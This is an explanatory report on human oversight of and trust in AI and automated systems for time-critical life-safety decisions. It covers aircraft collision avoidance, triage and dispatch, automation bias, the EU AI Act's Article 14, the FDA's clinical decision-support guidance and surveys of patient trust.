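# Human oversight and trust in AI used for life-safety decisions under time pressure

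## The basic terms of human oversight in life-safety decisions

A life-safety decision is one in which an error or delay can directly cause death or serious injury. The people who make such decisions include triage nurses, emergency call-takers, pilots, drivers and officials who order public warnings. Many of these decisions now involve automated systems. Some follow fixed rules that engineers wrote decades ago. Others are artificial intelligence (AI) in the current sense, meaning software that has learned its behaviour from data.

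Human oversight is the usual safeguard against errors by such a system. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as one or more people deliberately monitoring a system's operation and output and intervening when the risk warrants it. They judge its effectiveness by whether it makes harms fewer and less severe. By that standard, a person's presence in the control room does little by itself. The person also needs usable information, the skill to notice and interpret it, the authority to act, and enough time to do all this while intervention is still possible.

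### Time budgets

The time budget of a decision is the time between the first usable sign of danger and the last moment when action still helps. Only part of it is available for thinking, because the system needs time to detect the danger, the person needs time to notice the signal, and the action needs time to take effect.

When an early-warning system flags a hospital patient who is slowly getting worse, a doctor may have hours to decide what to do, enough time to go to the bedside, order a blood test and ask a colleague. An emergency call-taker has only minutes to work out from a stranger's description whether a collapsed person's heart has stopped, and each extra question delays chest compressions.

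Pilots may have only seconds to avoid a mid-air collision. Airliners carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS II, which queries the radio transponders of nearby aircraft. According to the FAA, the US aviation regulator, the system calculates the time to closest approach by dividing the distance to another aircraft by the closing speed. Two aircraft five nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots have 30 seconds. If the danger persists, the system announces a vertical manoeuvre, typically 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, according to the *ACAS Guide* (2025), a handbook from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL. The pilot must begin the manoeuvre within 5 seconds, or within 2½ if the system reverses or strengthens an earlier instruction.

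As a rough calculation, suppose the instruction comes 25 seconds ahead. A pilot who starts after 5 seconds and takes another 5 to settle into a climb of 1,500 feet a minute has 15 seconds left, enough to gain about 375 feet. A pilot who hesitates for 10 seconds longer gains only about 125 feet. The FAA analysed radar data and found that a displacement of less than 300 feet resolved the conflict in 90% of cases, so a 10-second hesitation can leave too little time to resolve it.

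Automatic emergency braking in a car has to act before a driver could take in a warning and move a foot to the pedal. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, use it as their example of an action too fast for anyone to correct as it happens.

### In the loop, on the loop and full automation

The phrase "human in the loop" is confusing partly because it has more than one origin. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to aviation, where the user must prevent unintended harm; to the debate on autonomous weapons, where a person authorises consequential actions; and to machine learning, where people's responses help train the model.

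Baum and Laux replace the metaphor with a causal test based on what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, nothing happens until a person approves the action or carries it out. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. They compare the first person to a gate and the second to a switch.

A pilot with TCAS II is in the loop. The system only announces and displays the manoeuvre, and the pilot has to disconnect the autopilot and fly it, except on certain Airbus aircraft whose autopilot can follow the instruction. A driver who supervises a self-driving car, ready to take over, is on the loop. Emergency braking is an example of full automation, which *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), a paper on critical infrastructure, describes as operation without routine human intervention, inside safety limits and with fallback mechanisms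 that people have set beforehand. People can still influence such a system before or after it acts. A driver or engineer can adjust how sensitive the brakes are before the journey, which Baum and Laux call anticipatory control, and the manufacturer can study past activations and change the software.

Approval and veto are levels 5 and 6 on a widely used ten-level scale of automation. At level 5 the computer acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person objects within a limited time. If the person responds too late, the system will have done nothing at level 5 but will already have acted at level 6. Which arrangement is safer depends on how often the system is wrong and on whether a wrong action would do more harm than a missed one.

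Neither position guarantees that anyone is exercising judgement. A process may require a person's approval to continue, but someone who clicks "approve" on every case contributes nothing to safety. Baum and Laux conclude that oversight in the strict sense is always on the loop, done by someone who stands outside the process and is prepared to correct it. In common usage, the term covers approval as well as supervision. This broader meaning suits life-safety work, where a pilot or a call-taker usually both runs the process and oversees it, but it hides the conflict Baum and Laux want to expose, which is that people are poorly placed to check a process they are busy running.

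### Systems that advise, raise an alarm or act

Systems differ in how they contribute to a decision, regardless of who holds the veto. An alarm signals a possible danger, and the person must work out what is wrong and what to do. An advisory system recommends an action, such as treating a particular patient first, and an acting system takes the action itself.

Aircraft collision avoidance uses alarms, advice and automatic action. The earlier signal from TCAS II, the traffic advisory, is an alarm. A recorded voice calls "Traffic, traffic" and a symbol on the display turns yellow or amber. *How TCAS Works*, an older slide from the Federation of American Scientists, gives the warning time as 20 to 48 seconds. The alarm is meant only to help the pilots find the other aircraft and prepare, and EUROCONTROL's rules forbid any manoeuvre in response to it. The later signal, the resolution advisory,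 is advice because it tells the pilots which manoeuvre to fly. When an Airbus autopilot flies that manoeuvre, the action is automatic.

Despite its name, a resolution advisory is mandatory: pilots must follow it at once unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and they must never manoeuvre against it. Advice in a life-safety setting may therefore leave a person to carry out the action with very little discretion. The FAA acknowledges that adequate separation depends on the pilot making the response on which the system's logic is based.

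Alarm compliance means responding when an alarm sounds, and reliance on silence, which the alarm literature often calls simply "reliance", means taking no precaution while it is silent. The positive predictive value of an alarm is the share of its activations that are true, and it can be low even for an accurate detector if the danger is rare. Repeated false alarms may produce the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond more slowly or less often. Collision avoidance devices of the late 1960s and early 1970s worked properly in staged encounters, but the FAA and the airlines concluded that in the crowded airspace around airports they would set off so many unnecessary alarms that crews would stop believing them.

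### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In this field, trust is a person's expectation that a system will help them reach a goal in an uncertain situation. The definition derives from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. Its main point is that trust is an attitude, whereas reliance, which means acting on the system's output, is a behaviour. In Lee and See's account, beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour, but any of these steps can fail. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on.

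Another much-cited definition, by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention than an attitude. *Trust Us*, a paper that compares the two definitions, reconciles them by proposing that people form the intention by weighing their attitude against the perceived risk. A doctor might think equally well of a program in routine and emergency work but use it only to sort routine scans, because a mistake in the emergency department would do more harm. Questionnaires that ask about "trust" may measure either the attitude or the intention.

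Trustworthiness is the degree to which a system's performance deserves trust, regardless of how people feel about it. FAA safety studies of TCAS II estimated that the system would reduce near mid-air collisions to less than a tenth of the number without it, but would also cause a few. On those estimates, it deserves a great deal of trust, but not unlimited trust.

Calibrated trust matches how dependable the system is in the situation at hand. Lee and See call too much trust overtrust and too little distrust. They add that good trust applies to particular functions rather than to the machine as a whole. TCAS II, for example, gives no protection against an aircraft without a working transponder, so a pilot who trusts it fully for other airliners should not trust it at all for a glider without one. Advertising or a friendly interface can worsen calibration by raising trust without improving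 the system.

### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to let automated output replace one's own checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues serve as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (a heuristic is a mental shortcut). Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on five studies, describes two kinds of error that this bias produces. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. They make a commission error when they follow wrong advice without checking it, or despite other evidence against it.

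In one of Skitka's studies, 80 students worked through simulated flights, tracking a target while they watched gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew that the gauges were always right but that the aid could be wrong. Students with the aid gave more correct responses overall. But when it failed to announce an event, they missed it more often than students without the aid, and when it gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, they followed it about two times in three. Afterwards they estimated its accuracy at about 82%, when the true figure was 94%. They trusted the aid too little yet relied on it too much, which is a good reason to measure trust and reliance separately. These were students with nothing at stake, and professionals may behave differently. The same pattern of errors appeared in the simulated prescribing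 tasks of *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, where participants missed dangerous prescriptions when the software gave no alert and also acted on false alerts.

The opposite failure is to ignore good advice. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named the two failures misuse, meaning overreliance on automation, and disuse, meaning its neglect or rejection. Researchers still use these terms. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene while a faulty navigation system let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. The crew had plenty of time to check the system but saw no reason to. Lee and See's example of disuse is paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit. In aviation, disuse can also harm people on other aircraft, because a crew that does not respond to a resolution advisory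 reduces the other aircraft's protection as well as its own.

Refusing advice is disuse if the advice was right and sound judgement if it was wrong, but the person often cannot find out which in the time available. Telling people to be more sceptical may therefore only replace commission errors with disuse. Any remedy has to help them tell good advice from bad before they must decide.

### Older automation and modern AI

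FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of its human factors design standard, defines automation as a device or system that independently performs a function a human used to perform. An autopilot and a neural network that reads scans both fit this definition. Researchers study the two together because the people overseeing them have very similar tasks. They must watch the output, judge whether to believe it, and step in before it is too late. Some of the best evidence on that task comes from cockpits and control rooms that contained no AI. That evidence applies only partly to modern AI, because modern AI differs from earlier automation in at least three ways that affect the overseer.

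A model that has learned from examples makes statistical errors, which may occur wherever a case differs from its training data. Nobody can write a table of the cases it will get wrong, whereas EUROCONTROL can publish a table of the kinds of aircraft that TCAS II will not detect, and pilots can learn it. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* warns that a usually reliable model may confidently but wrongly predict a low cancer risk from an unfamiliar image, and that a busy clinician may not question the prediction. People also cannot predict the errors from how difficult a task seems to them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, call the performance of general-purpose AI "jagged" because leading systems excelled at some hard tasks and still failed at some that seemed simple.

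Many newer systems also answer in fluent language, which may convey more confidence than the underlying output warrants and so make automation bias more likely. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls this a plausible concern but notes that the studies it found had not tested it directly.

Finally, a learned system's behaviour can change. Older automation changes too, but in numbered versions. Regulators found that pilots sometimes responded to the TCAS instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" by moving the wrong way, so version 7.1 replaced it with "Level off, level off". The change was made under a published standard, with time to train crews. Gaube and colleagues point to a less visible change, model drift, in which a model's performance shifts over time. An experienced nurse's sense of when to believe the system may then go out of date without anyone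 noticing.

### Kinds of evidence

Claims about oversight rest on several kinds of evidence, each with its own limits. Arguments and laws establish what overseers should be able to do and who is responsible for a failure, but a duty to intervene does not prove that anyone can do so in 15 seconds. Surveys record the trust people report, not what the same people would do with an alarm sounding. Models estimate how much time and attention a supervisor would need, and these estimates are only as good as the reaction times and error rates used to make them. Laboratory experiments can isolate a cause because researchers change one thing and hold the rest constant, though participants know that nobody will die. Trials and field studies observe working staff with real patients and callers, but they often include too few deaths to reveal a difference in survival. Operating records cover enough flights,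 journeys or warnings to capture rare events, yet they seldom show what would have happened without the person or without the machine. Accident reports reconstruct a failure second by second but do not show how often the same arrangement worked.

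## Arguments and laws in favour of human oversight

Lawmakers and researchers give five main arguments for human oversight: people catch machine errors, they supply context and moral judgment, someone has to answer for the outcome, the public accepts a system more readily when a person decides, and users who understand a system know when to trust it. Each argument depends on assumptions, some of which can fail when time is short.

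### What a person is supposed to add

One argument for human oversight is that a person can catch the machine's errors. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes people as a fallback when a system breaks down and as detectors of inaccurate or discriminatory output. A second check helps only if the person makes different mistakes from the machine. If a triage program and a nurse both overlook the same unusual heart attack, the second assessment doesn't help the patient. The person must also spot the error in time to correct it, which is harder with a wrong triage score than with a blank screen because a wrong score looks exactly like a right one. Gaube and colleagues rank detecting an inadequate output as more demanding than taking over from a failed system.

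The argument from judgment is that some decisions depend on circumstances nobody foresaw, while software applies rules or patterns settled in advance. Ben Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that human discretion is most valuable where goals conflict and cases are hard to classify beforehand. For instance, a dispatcher deciding which of two callers gets the only ambulance may know that a bridge closed an hour ago. The argument assumes that the person knows or values something the system leaves out, and that the procedure lets them act on it. Pilots have almost no such discretion when the collision-avoidance system TCAS II issues a resolution advisory. Following the advisory is mandatory, which puts a predictable response ahead of a considered one when only seconds remain.

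Others want a person in charge because someone must answer for the outcome. But appointing a person does not by itself make them responsible, because philosophers usually also require that their actions could affect the outcome and that they understood the situation well enough. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on drone oversight, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash. These are only reported feelings, but they closely match the philosophers' two conditions. Who gets blamed after an accident is a separate question.

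Human oversight may also make people more willing to accept an AI system, which matters because a system can't help patients who refuse it or residents who ignore its warnings. Green cites research in which people considered decisions by algorithms less trustworthy and less fair than decisions by humans. Surveys can measure how much having a human decision-maker changes these attitudes. Unlike the other arguments, this one would apply equally if the human overseer did nothing, so it gives no reason to think that oversight makes the system safer.

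### Lee and See on understanding and trust

Lee and See's 2004 review gives the most developed form of the argument from understanding. In their account, people base their trust in automation on information about its performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does, including its past reliability. Process is how it works and whether its method suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and for what use. For TCAS II, performance is its record of correct advisories, process is how it calculates the time to closest approach from transponder replies, and purpose is to prevent a collision when other means of keeping aircraft apart have failed.

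A record of past performance gives the user an average, which can mislead. Suppose a triage program ranks 99% of adults correctly but only 60% of children, and one patient in ten is a child, so its overall accuracy is about 95%. A nurse who knows only that figure will trust the program slightly too little with adults and far too much with children. A nurse who also knows that the developers trained it on adult records, for use in adult clinics, has good reason to trust it a little more with adults and to assess every child independently.

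On Lee and See's account, understandable design should calibrate trust, not merely raise it. Researchers can test this by checking whether users who understand a system follow more of its right advice and less of its wrong advice, since merely raising trust would lead them to follow more of both. Lee and See urge designers to aim for appropriate trust, not greater trust, for example by showing operators the system's past performance and by simplifying its algorithms enough for operators to understand them.

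The prediction depends on explanations that describe the system accurately and help users tell when it works from when it fails. A plausible explanation that does neither may raise trust in every case, including those where the system fails, and Green cites experiments in which explanations had that effect. A pilot can learn how TCAS II works in a classroom, months before needing it, whereas an explanation that appears on a screen during an emergency takes up some of the time available to respond. Teaching users about a learned model in advance is harder because its errors are less predictable.

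### Four conditions and a ten-second budget

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat reducing risk as the goal of oversight and name four conditions an overseer must meet to achieve it: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. To see how time pressure affects each one, suppose an alarm sounds ten seconds before it is too late to act.

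An overseer has causal power if they can change what the system does or what follows from it. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. Ten seconds is plenty of time to press a working stop button on a factory robot, but too little for a pilot to answer a resolution advisory, because establishing the climb alone takes about that long. Causal power therefore depends on how fast the action takes effect as well as on the overseer's authority.

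Epistemic access means knowing that a risk is imminent and which action would avert it, though the knowledge need not be complete. Of the four conditions, a ten-second limit weakens this one most. In that time a trained person can recognise a familiar pattern, but cannot read a patient's history or question a caller again. An advisory system can name an action, but the overseer has no time to check whether the advice is right.

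Self-control is the ability to decide on an action and carry it through. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person who sees a robot about to injure a worker and hits the stop button has made a real decision, even in a split second, though they concede that others might call it a reflex. So a ten-second limit does not rule out self-control. An overseer is more likely to lose it before the alarm, through lack of sleep or because watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is dull enough to make anyone's mind wander.

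An overseer with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risk and gives proper weight to other interests. Wanting to do the job takes no time, but conflicting motives can make an overseer hesitate. Sterz and colleagues warn that overseers who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful output stand if they think they could not justify rejecting it. A long period without trouble can also produce what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey call "learned carelessness".

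Sterz and colleagues list time pressure as a threat to causal power and epistemic access but not to self-control or intentions, which fits the ten-second case. An organisation has to secure self-control and intentions beforehand, through shift lengths, workload and incentives. They also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together amount to moral responsibility. If they are right, an overseer who had no time to learn what was happening was not responsible for the result, and the organisation that appointed them has neither a safeguard nor anyone who can fairly be held accountable for the failure. Gaube and colleagues call this an illusion of human control.

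Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave words such as "sufficient" vague in their four conditions, because a university admissions tool and a factory robot need different kinds of overseer. Their definition therefore does not determine whether ten seconds is enough for a given task, which depends on measured reaction times.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes oversight a design requirement. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers, meaning the companies that develop high-risk systems, must build them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. "As appropriate and proportionate", the overseers must be able to:

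- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state.

These abilities correspond fairly well to causal power and epistemic access. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to ensure that overseers have competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 does not mention how long an overseer has to act. The stop button also suits some life-safety systems better than others. A robot arm that stops is usually safe, but stopping a triage program in a crowded emergency department leaves the nurse with the whole queue and less time to sort it.

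Lawyers and psychologists have criticised the AI Act's clause on automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the clause places the duty on providers, although the bias also arises from the context in which people use a system. They doubt that a requirement of awareness is easy to enforce. Sterz and colleagues find it odd that the Act names one bias among many and leaves out exhaustion and motivation. An overseer who is aware of automation bias may still have no time to check the system's output.

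Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Under point 5(d) of Annex III, these include AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches police, firefighters or medical aid or sets their priorities, or triages emergency patients. The European Commission interprets the high-risk categories in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) and gives examples for this one on its *Essential Services* page. In the draft, software that listens to a call and helps the call-taker recognise a life-threatening emergency is high-risk. So is software that ranks waiting calls, even though the call-taker makes the decision. Point 5(d) does not cover tools that only transcribe calls and pick out keywords, or tools that forecast floods without dispatching anyone.

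At the end of 2026, Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. The duties for Annex III systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them, partly because the technical standards needed for compliance were late. Article 14 will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

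Systems on the market before those dates come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A public ambulance service that installs a call-sorting program in early 2027 could run it for more than three years, without significantly changing its design, before Article 14 applies.

Article 14 does not apply directly to aircraft and cars, which have their own safety laws, listed in Section B of Annex I. The 2026 amendment moved machinery to the same section. Article 14's oversight duty will therefore apply to dispatch and triage, where people usually have minutes to decide, but not directly to collision avoidance or emergency braking, where they have seconds or less.

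### The FDA's exemption for software that a clinician can check

US law starts from the opposite end. A clinician's ability to check a program can exempt it from regulation as a medical device. Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its guidance on the subject. Software must meet four criteria, which Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) discusses:

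1. It does not process medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, for example about a patient.
3. It supports a health professional by giving recommendations.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software for time-critical decisions automatically failed the third criterion and was therefore regulated as a device. The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026, and lawyers disagree about the effect on such software. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* says that the language on automation bias and time-critical decisions moved to the fourth criterion. An analysis in the National Law Review adds that the FDA will now weigh how urgent the decision is and how automated the software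 is, but that at least one passage still treats time-critical software as failing the third criterion, perhaps by mistake. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* interprets the revised guidance as keeping such software under device regulation. A company that sells an alert for emergency departments would be unwise to assume that the alert is exempt from device regulation.

Under the revision, the FDA also no longer intends to enforce the device rules for software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The National Law Review notes that the guidance does not explain how the agency will judge appropriateness. A single recommendation gives a hurried clinician nothing to compare it with. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call it unusual that the FDA made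 such changes without seeking public comment. FDA commissioner Marty Makary presented the new guidance as cutting unnecessary regulation, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental shift, because most existing policies remain.

The FDA addresses time pressure more directly than Article 14 does. It treats urgency as a reason to doubt that clinicians really check the software's output, and to examine the software itself instead.

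### Green's objection

Green examined 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress human discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. Green objects that all three approaches assume people can reliably check an algorithm's output, which they mostly cannot. London police judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. US judges often overrode risk scores to detain defendants whom the algorithm recommended for release. Training can reduce automation bias but does not eliminate it. Green thinks oversight is inherently difficult because agencies adopt an algorithm on the grounds that it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions.

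Rules that require human oversight may do harm if the oversight does not work, because they give officials a false sense of security and a reason to adopt systems that they should have rejected. They also shift blame from the people who bought the system to the people who operate it. When police in Detroit arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match, the technology vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The FDA's exemption is open to Green's criticism, since it can free a program from regulation on the grounds that a clinician is there to check it. The FDA's doubts about urgent decisions partly answer this criticism.

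It is unclear how far the objection applies to life-safety decisions, because most of Green's examples come from courts, police departments and welfare agencies, where people do not have to decide within seconds. People who oversee algorithms badly when they have time to think are unlikely to do better under time pressure. But the algorithms in those examples often predict something the overseer cannot observe, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, whereas a triage nurse can look at the patient and a pilot can sometimes see the other aircraft. Green also acknowledges an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Sterz and colleagues describe the research overall as mixed and warn against dismissing oversight before anyone has defined what makes it effective.

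### Institutional oversight, tests and better design

Green proposes supervising algorithms through "institutional oversight". An agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the justification before the agency could use the algorithm. The justification depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, relative to the stakes. A trustworthy algorithm can largely make a decision that needs little discretion, and too much human involvement could make the results worse. An untrustworthy algorithm should have no part in a decision that needs a lot of discretion. In the mixed cases, people should decide by default, with help from the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions. By this reasoning, machines should largely handle collision avoidance, and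 people should largely decide whom to treat first after a bombing.

Green would also require agencies to test whether human oversight works. Developers would first study how lay people use the algorithm, then how practitioners use it, and the agency would adopt it only if the overseers could perform the role planned for them. After adoption, the agency would keep recording overrides, because the way people use an algorithm can change over time. Tests for a life-safety system would have to run at the speed of the real task, since a nurse who finds an error in two minutes may miss it in ten seconds.

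Other researchers have more confidence in better design. Sterz and colleagues suggest training overseers on examples of system errors, showing them only the outputs that need review, and letting them form their own view before they see the machine's. An overseer with ten seconds has no time to form a view first, but training takes place beforehand. Faas and colleagues add that oversight has to be a tolerable job. In their workshops, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, which is less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The groups were small and no one was in danger, but a nurse who must review every score from a triage program faces a similar problem.

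Gaube and colleagues propose dividing oversight into several layers. At the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects an error in one patient's report. At the systemic layer, developers look for patterns over days or weeks and retrain or redesign the system, while compliance officers ensure that the organisation meets its legal duties. Systemic oversight avoids the ten-second problem because it allows much more time, but it protects later patients rather than the one whose case revealed the fault.

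## Surveys of trust in overseen AI

Surveys can partly test whether people accept an AI system more readily when a person oversees it. *Human oversight of AI*, a review for general readers in the online psychology magazine In-Mind, finds strong evidence that adding a human makes people more willing to adopt AI, but only limited evidence that the human reduces the risks. It describes two imaginary hospitals that plan treatment with the same program, DocBot. The first lets the program decide, while the second has doctors review its plans. People may prefer the second because they expect a doctor to consider their circumstances, explain the plan, change it if they object and answer for any mistake.

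### The studies behind the claim

In-Mind cites two sources for the claim about willingness. One is a 2021 review by Langer and Landers of how workers and outside observers react to automated decisions, a subject only loosely related to emergencies. The other is about medical advice, and its results do not support the claim.

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people short written exchanges in which a patient asks about a problem such as acid reflux and receives an answer. Everyone read the same answers, but some believed a doctor had written them, some an AI chatbot, and the rest a doctor and AI together. In the first of two experiments, people rated the doctor's answers as slightly more reliable than the chatbot's (by 0.28 standard deviations) and the joint answers (by 0.29). Ratings of the chatbot's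 answers and the joint answers did not differ. The second experiment, with a representative British sample, produced the same pattern, and people were also less willing to follow advice if they thought AI was involved.

ChatGPT had drafted every answer and a doctor had checked it, but people trusted the answers less under this accurate label than under the false one that credited a doctor alone. In a later study by the same researchers, *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,276 adults gave a doctor who used AI for diagnosis an average trustworthiness rating of 3.62, compared with 3.88 for a doctor described without any mention of AI.

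Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) provide better support for In-Mind's claim in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 3,000 US adults to imagine having a rash that might be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. In the scenario, a booth photographs the rash and an AI model makes an initial diagnosis. Respondents saw pairs of visits with randomly varied features and chose one visit from each pair, which let the researchers estimate each feature's effect. A clinician's presence made people 18 percentage points more likely to choose a visit, and FDA approval made them 11 points more likely. The AI's performance mattered most. Compared with an AI that did worse than a general practitioner, one that did as well raised the chance by 19 points, and one that did better than a specialist raised it by 32.

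The two results may differ because the researchers asked the question differently. Bracic and colleagues listed "Clinician present during the visit" as a yes or no beside the other features, so respondents could see what they would lose. Participants in the experiments by Reis and colleagues each saw only one label, so they could not compare labels. A clinician in the room may also reassure people more than one who edits a text out of sight. But Bracic and colleagues never told respondents that the clinician would check the AI's diagnosis. Some respondents may have wanted an examination, or just someone to talk to, so the 18 points measure the appeal of a clinician's presence, which may differ from the appeal of oversight.

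### Who judges first

*Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 489 and then 570 people in Germany imagined four visits to an eye doctor who used AI, one of them an emergency with a detached retina. In some versions the AI only highlighted features in the images, and in others it also suggested a diagnosis. The second experiment also varied whether the doctor looked at the AI's output immediately or only after making an independent assessment.

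Trust in the decision fell when the AI suggested a diagnosis from the start. In the second experiment, it averaged 4.87 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.17 for a doctor without AI. When the doctor judged first and then consulted the same kind of AI, trust averaged 5.35. The pattern was similar in all four cases, including the emergency. In their written comments, participants worried that a wrong suggestion would bias the doctor. The participants were mostly women in their mid-twenties, many studying part-time, so their views may not represent those of older patients.

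Judging first takes time and may not improve decisions when time is short. Söffker and Shyshova (2025), in *Reliability or ethics*, a paper for the European safety conference ESREL, argue that giving people the final say provides psychological security, and they weigh that benefit against error rates. In the experiment they report, participants had between 5 and 10 seconds to recognise objects in road traffic. People working alone made errors in about 22% of cases. When the AI marked objects first and people checked the markings, about 20% of the results were wrong. When people judged first and the AI then prompted them to reconsider any disagreement, about 30% were wrong. The order that reassured the German respondents was therefore the less accurate one on this task. Eye diagnosis is a different task, and Schaffernak and colleagues cite research in which judging first reduced overreliance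 on AI, but a procedure that people trust in a questionnaire can still lead to more errors under time pressure.

Söffker and Shyshova put the AI's error rate at 11% and conclude that it outperformed every arrangement that included a person. That comparison is weak because the 11% is derived from the model's average precision, a standard score for object detection, which measures something different from the participants' error rate. The AI's error rate also appears higher in their own counts. In 3,390 cases where the AI went first, people accepted 295 wrong results and changed 496 others to the right answer. If each of those changes replaced a wrong marking, the AI was wrong at least 23% of the time, and the people checking it helped slightly.

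### Whether explanations raise trust

None of these experiments varied whether anyone explained how the AI worked. The evidence on explanation comes mainly from asking people whether they want one. Some of the German respondents wrote that they would trust the decision more if the doctor had explained the AI or its results. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a study of acute-care staff, 79% agreed that understanding how AI produces its output increases trust, while 47% agreed that AI is reliable and accurate. The sample was small, so the first figure has a wide margin, from 67% to 88%. These answers are also predictions, and people may behave differently when they see an actual explanation.

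Bracic and colleagues varied what respondents knew about the system. Hearing that developers had trained it on data representative of the US population raised the chance of choosing a visit by 12 percentage points compared with hearing nothing. Hearing that the data came disproportionately from white, male and wealthy people made no significant difference. Respondents may have already assumed the worst when they heard nothing, or they may not have seen the skewed data as a warning. If understanding calibrates trust, as Lee and See theorize, people should respond to bad news about a system as well as good.

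The content of advice may affect trust more than its source. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (2026), a survey experiment, found that people rated advice credited to a nurse as somewhat more credible than the same kind of advice credited to AI, but that whether the advice sounded intuitive had a larger effect, particularly when the risk was high. This is a problem for life-safety systems, because advice is most useful when it is right and the person would otherwise have done something else.

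### Preferences in Switzerland and in aviation

Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed representative samples of about 1,500 Swiss adults in early 2022 and mid-2023, before and after the launch of ChatGPT. For several kinds of decision, respondents could choose a human alone, a human with AI assistance, an AI with possible human intervention, or an AI alone. The two middle options correspond roughly to a human in the loop and a human on the loop. Support for a human alone rose from 18% to 26%, so about three-quarters of answers in the later survey still allowed AI some part. The surveys cannot show that ChatGPT caused the change, and the later one is now more than three years old.

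Aviation staff are also divided. About two-thirds of the professionals surveyed by EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, rejected at least one use of AI. According to Digital Watch's *EASA survey reveals cautious optimism over aviation AI ethics*, the survey described eight hypothetical uses, and acceptance averaged 4.4 out of 7. Respondents feared that people would lose their skills if AI took over their tasks. A strong majority wanted EASA and the national authorities to supervise AI in aviation, though EASA itself ran the survey. Regulators do this work before and between flights.

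### What emergency and hospital staff ask for

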